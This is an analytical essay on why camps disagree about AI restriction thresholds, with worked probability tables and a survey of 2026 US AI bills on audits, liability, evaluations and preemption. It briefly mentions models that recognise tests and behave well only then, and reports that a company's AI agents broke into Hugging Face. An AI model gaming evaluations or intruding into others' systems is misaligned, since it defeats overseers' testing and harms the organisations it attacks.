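Suppose that restricting a model causes a loss of 100, in any unit, but prevents a possible harm. People who estimate that harm at 10,000 would restrict the model once the probability of harm exceeded 1%, while people who estimate it at 200 would wait until 50%. If both groups agree that the probability is 10%, the first expects a loss of 1,000 from not restricting the model and the second expects a loss of 20, so only the first would restrict it. A better test that confirmed the 10% figure would not change either group's decision.

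The same arithmetic explains why the two camps can agree on less burdensome rules. Suppose a reporting duty imposes a burden of 1 and would prevent one in ten catastrophes. The high-loss camp would want it if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.1%, and the low-loss camp if it were above 5%, so both want it at 10%.

In practice, people's estimates of the loss can differ by far more than a factor of 50. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone will estimate a much larger loss than someone who has a bad cyberattack in mind.

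### The same test result, read differently

People also start with different *priors*, the probabilities they assign before seeing a test result. Take a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The table shows what it would do to 1,000 models:

| Prior | Dangerous models | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
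|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% | 9% |

Someone who starts out thinking that 2% of models are dangerous should conclude that a flagged model is probably safe, because there are so many more safe models for the test to flag by mistake. Someone who starts with a much higher estimate could use the same test correctly and conclude that the model is probably dangerous.

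Combining the two priors with the two estimates of the loss gives four positions:

| Prior | Loss | Trigger | If the test flags the model | If the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10,000 | 1% | Restrict | Restrict |
| 30% | 200 | 50% | Restrict | Allow |
| 2% | 10,000 | 1% | Restrict | Allow |
| 2% | 200 | 50% | Allow | Allow |

The result makes no difference to the people in the top and bottom rows. They might still campaign together for a law that requires the test, each expecting the result to change other people's minds.

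More evidence could eventually change their minds. If two independent tests both flagged the model, a 2% prior would rise to 57%, and if the model passed three independent tests, a 30% prior would fall to about 0.5%. But tests of the same model are rarely independent. A model that recognises one test and behaves well for that reason may recognise the others too.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats every mistake as recoverable. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a regulator has a reason to act before it is sure that the model is dangerous. Opponents of restrictions can make a similar argument, because a start-up that goes bankrupt during a six-month suspension doesn't come back when officials decide that its model was harmless.

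A restriction may also fail to prevent the harm. If a rival is about to release a similar model, stopping one company might avert only a twentieth of the expected loss. The high-loss camp's trigger then rises from 1% to 20%, so at an agreed probability of 10% it would not restrict the model. Anthropic used reasoning of this kind when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause. People who are very worried about AI can therefore oppose restricting one company while supporting a limit that binds all of them. Falling behind a rival may also do serious harm, which would raise the trigger further.

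Distrust can lead people to choose a higher or lower trigger. People who expect officials to use an emergency power against companies they dislike will count that as a harm, even if the first use would be justified. People who distrust developers will discount the developers' tests. If the test above catches only 40% of dangerous models, a pass lowers a 30% prior to 22% instead of 9%. Distrust also makes people care about who decides, and no choice of threshold will resolve that concern.

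### Agreeing without the same reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases where people agree on a rule or decision but not on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, since its drafters came from very different religious and political traditions.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers concerned about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those concerned about much more powerful future systems. Both groups could support rules on military AI, for example. Stix and Maas thought such agreements suited urgent problems where the underlying dispute was unlikely to end soon. They listed different views on "the threshold of probability required before far-reaching action" among the possible causes of the split between the two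 groups, but thought disagreements about what policy could usefully achieve today probably mattered more.

People who want different outcomes can still agree on testing and reporting. A published test result can be useful to a campaigner who wants a halt, an investor who expects it to show that the fears are exaggerated, and an official who hasn't decided, and none of them has to give anything up when it comes out. But a restriction trigger determines whether the developer may release the model, so some of these people will get the outcome they opposed.

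Legislators can postpone that choice by writing a vague word such as "unreasonable" into the trigger, but a judge or an official then has to make it in the first real case. Stix and Maas similarly warned that a sloppy agreement might settle on a principle such as responsible development, which commits nobody to anything, instead of something concrete such as a certification scheme with specified tests. They also called these agreements a stopgap and warned that they could break down suddenly because nobody had worked out where they ended.

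Rivals can sometimes agree on a restriction without sharing aims. Stix and Maas cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. Each government preferred the limit to an arms race. A restriction on AI could work the same way, but only if every party preferred it to no restriction, and some parties to the current disputes don't.

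### Commercial interest

A developer pays most of the cost of a restriction, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a developer agrees with the high-loss camp that the loss would be 10,000, but it would bear only 2% of that loss and counts only its own share. It then weighs a cost of 100 against a loss of 200, so it acts when the probability of catastrophe reaches 50%, as the low-loss camp does. An outsider can't tell from the developer's choices whether it expects a small loss or is ignoring the losses of others.

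When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law, SB 315, he said that Congress and the president had not passed something similar because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

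Commercial interest can also explain the endorsements. Hashim took them as a sign that the companies didn't expect compliance to be onerous. A threshold can't explain why a company supports a requirement that would apply to it, but a company that already does most of what a law requires loses little by supporting that law.

The explanation fits the law's opponents less well. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, fought SB 315 even though the bill's audits apply only to the largest developers. After the bill passed, the advocacy arm of a super PAC partly funded by the same firm announced its support.

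OpenAI's change of mind in California is also hard to interpret. In August it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation, or the break-in may have convinced it that the danger was greater than it had thought.

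The better test is to compare how companies with similar interests respond to the same bill. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and are large enough to face the heaviest duties under every state law, yet they took opposite sides on liability in Illinois and on evaluations in Massachusetts. Each position could have a commercial motive. Anthropic's customers, for instance, may value its reputation for caution. But knowing those motives would have done little to help predict that the two companies would agree on SB 315.

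### Preemption of state law

The June fight over the Great American AI Act is the clearest case of people objecting to a bill for reasons other than its threshold. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, almost the same minimum as in the state laws. It would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

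Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but didn't think it did enough to justify overriding the states. Neither man asked for a lower harm threshold in the statements Roll Call quoted.

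Bullock explains why the wording alarmed them. He thinks courts would judge a state law by its practical effect, so a state couldn't escape the ban by regulating the sale of a model in order to change how the developer trained it. The Supreme Court took this approach when California banned the sale of meat from mistreated pigs. It treated the ban as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI that impersonates a child in sexual conversations, and perhaps many state laws on children's use of chatbots.

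He worries even more about laws that states haven't written yet. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that a good law from 2026 might still be the only one years later, when models are much more dangerous. The dispute over preemption is therefore partly about future thresholds, because preemption determines whether a state may set a stricter trigger next year. Someone who is content with the current threshold may still oppose preemption to keep that option open.

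Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Hashim that every strong state law also gives safety advocates "a stronger hand to play" in Washington. Companies want federal preemption because they want one set of rules. In Illinois, industry lobbyists urged legislators to copy California and New York and so create a "de facto" national standard, the newspaper group CNHI reported. A company can want that uniformity whether the trigger is high or low. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5.

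### Liability in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing Illinois bills on what should happen after an AI catastrophe. OpenAI supported SB 3444, under which a developer would not be liable if its frontier model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and the law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

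Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). It supported SB 3261, which would require public plans for safety and child protection and a system for reporting incidents. SB 3261 set its catastrophe level at 50 deaths or serious injuries, half the figure in SB 3444, but OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about who should pay for the harm.

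Lowering a threshold makes a law that imposes duties stricter, but it makes a liability shield more generous to developers. Under SB 3444, a careless developer could be sued over 99 deaths but not over 100, so anyone who wanted developers to be more careful would have wanted a higher number. The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or for more than $100 million, according to The New American, a conservative magazine. Accepting either criterion would burden more companies in a law that imposes duties, but here it would protect more of them.

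An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The legal scholars Munis consulted were unconvinced. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter under the law on highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

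The scholars' criticism is stronger for a catastrophe than for an ordinary accident. A developer that expects to pay for only 2% of the harm has too little reason to prevent it, and liability can raise that share. A liability shield would lower it in the cases where the loss is largest. Even full liability has limits, since no company can pay out more than it owns.

Liability therefore explains a split between two companies that accepted the same 10^26 line and then endorsed the same audit law within weeks. It can also affect triggers indirectly, because a developer that expects to pay for a disaster will hold back a risky model sooner.

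### Evaluations in Massachusetts

In July, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with an AI section that would impose no restrictions but would require large developers to hire an independent evaluator at least once every 120 days. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* requires the evaluator to assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the developer's models can automate AI research. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

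The split over this proposal suggests that the camps disagree about measurement as well as restrictions. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project also supported it. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI and Google opposed it. Evaluators would look for catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion in property damage, so the harm level was not the problem.

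OpenAI preferred a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, which mainly checks whether a company follows its own rules. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, compared that audit to a car inspection that tests the brake lights and wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He also argued that different rules in each state would cause confusion without making anyone safer.

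The comparison with cars is fair about the workload, but models change faster than cars. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7. At that pace, a company would release eight or nine models between yearly audits and about three between the Massachusetts evaluations. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could also do well in the Illinois audit.

OpenAI warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. The text requires a developer to engage an evaluator within 30 days *after* publishing a risk report, so it doesn't obviously delay a release. A company might still hold back a model if it feared a damaging public finding soon after release, and staff who help the evaluators would have less time for other work.

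This dispute may still be about thresholds. Frequent public findings of danger could persuade legislators to add a restriction later, so a company that wants a high trigger has a reason to resist the evaluations that produce them. OpenAI hasn't given that as its reason, and its federal blueprint asks for mandatory government testing before release. It seems to object mostly to the depth and frequency of the evaluations, and to a state ordering them.

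The proposal may never become law. The House passed its version of the wider bill, which lacks the AI section, by 148 votes to 2, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the bill will fail unless both chambers pass a compromise by 5 January 2027.

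### Designs that might narrow the gap

Legislators and companies have tried several ways to make a trigger acceptable to people who would choose different ones:

| Design | Example | Support | Opposition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties for larger developers | Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Secure AI Project, nearly all legislators | American Innovators Network | Law |
| Temporary orders | FRONTIER Act | Sponsors from both parties | Anthropic's leaked draft would have a judge decide first | Proposed |
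| Scheduled review of the threshold | California SB 53 | Anthropic; OpenAI now wants a stronger law | OpenAI at first | Law |
| Preemption that expires | Great American AI Act, three years | Sponsors from both parties | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Alliance for Secure AI | Draft |
| Several measures of capability | Loss, benchmarks and other tests | OpenAI and Anthropic, in principle | Critics who would stop or slow development now | No agreed limit |

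Graduated tiers have won the broadest support. They keep duties light where the danger is probably small, and even camps with very different estimates of the loss can agree on duties that are light enough. So far, however, no tier in state law leads to a restriction.

Temporary orders could help the two camps agree on restrictions. Suppose a full restriction causes a loss of 100, while a short hold causes a loss of 5 and settles whether a model is dangerous. If both camps put the chance of danger at 10%, each expects a total loss of 15 from supporting the hold, made up of 5 for the hold itself and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 to a full restriction. That is less than the 20 the low-loss camp expects to lose from immediate release and the 100 the high-loss camp expects to lose from restricting the model at once, so both should prefer the hold.

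This works only if the hold produces evidence and then ends. If officials keep renewing it without learning anything, the low-loss camp is left with a restriction it never wanted. The FRONTIER Act's limits on renewal address part of this problem, but a hold also requires trust in whoever orders it.

Scheduled review suits what Stix and Maas call a stopgap because it sets a date for reopening the argument. It helps less if only one side can gain from the review, as under the FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Safety groups still disliked preemption with a three-year limit, which seemed too long to them in a field that changes this quickly.

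Combining measures makes it harder to game any one of them, but people then have to choose whether the trigger requires every measure to flag a model or only one. Suppose two independent tests each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Requiring both flags would catch 64% of the dangerous models and wrongly stop 1% of the safe ones. Requiring only one would catch 96% and wrongly stop 19%. The high-loss camp would generally prefer to require one flag and the low-loss camp both, so they could still disagree about the trigger.

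A graduated rule could use both triggers, with one flag leading to a short hold and two flags to a full restriction. Someone with a 2% prior who puts the loss at 200 would accept both steps, since one flag justifies the hold and two raise the probability above 50%. The FRONTIER Act's provisional and final orders follow a similar pattern. Neither scheme would satisfy someone with a 30% prior who puts the loss at 10,000, because they would want to restrict the model even after it had passed a test.
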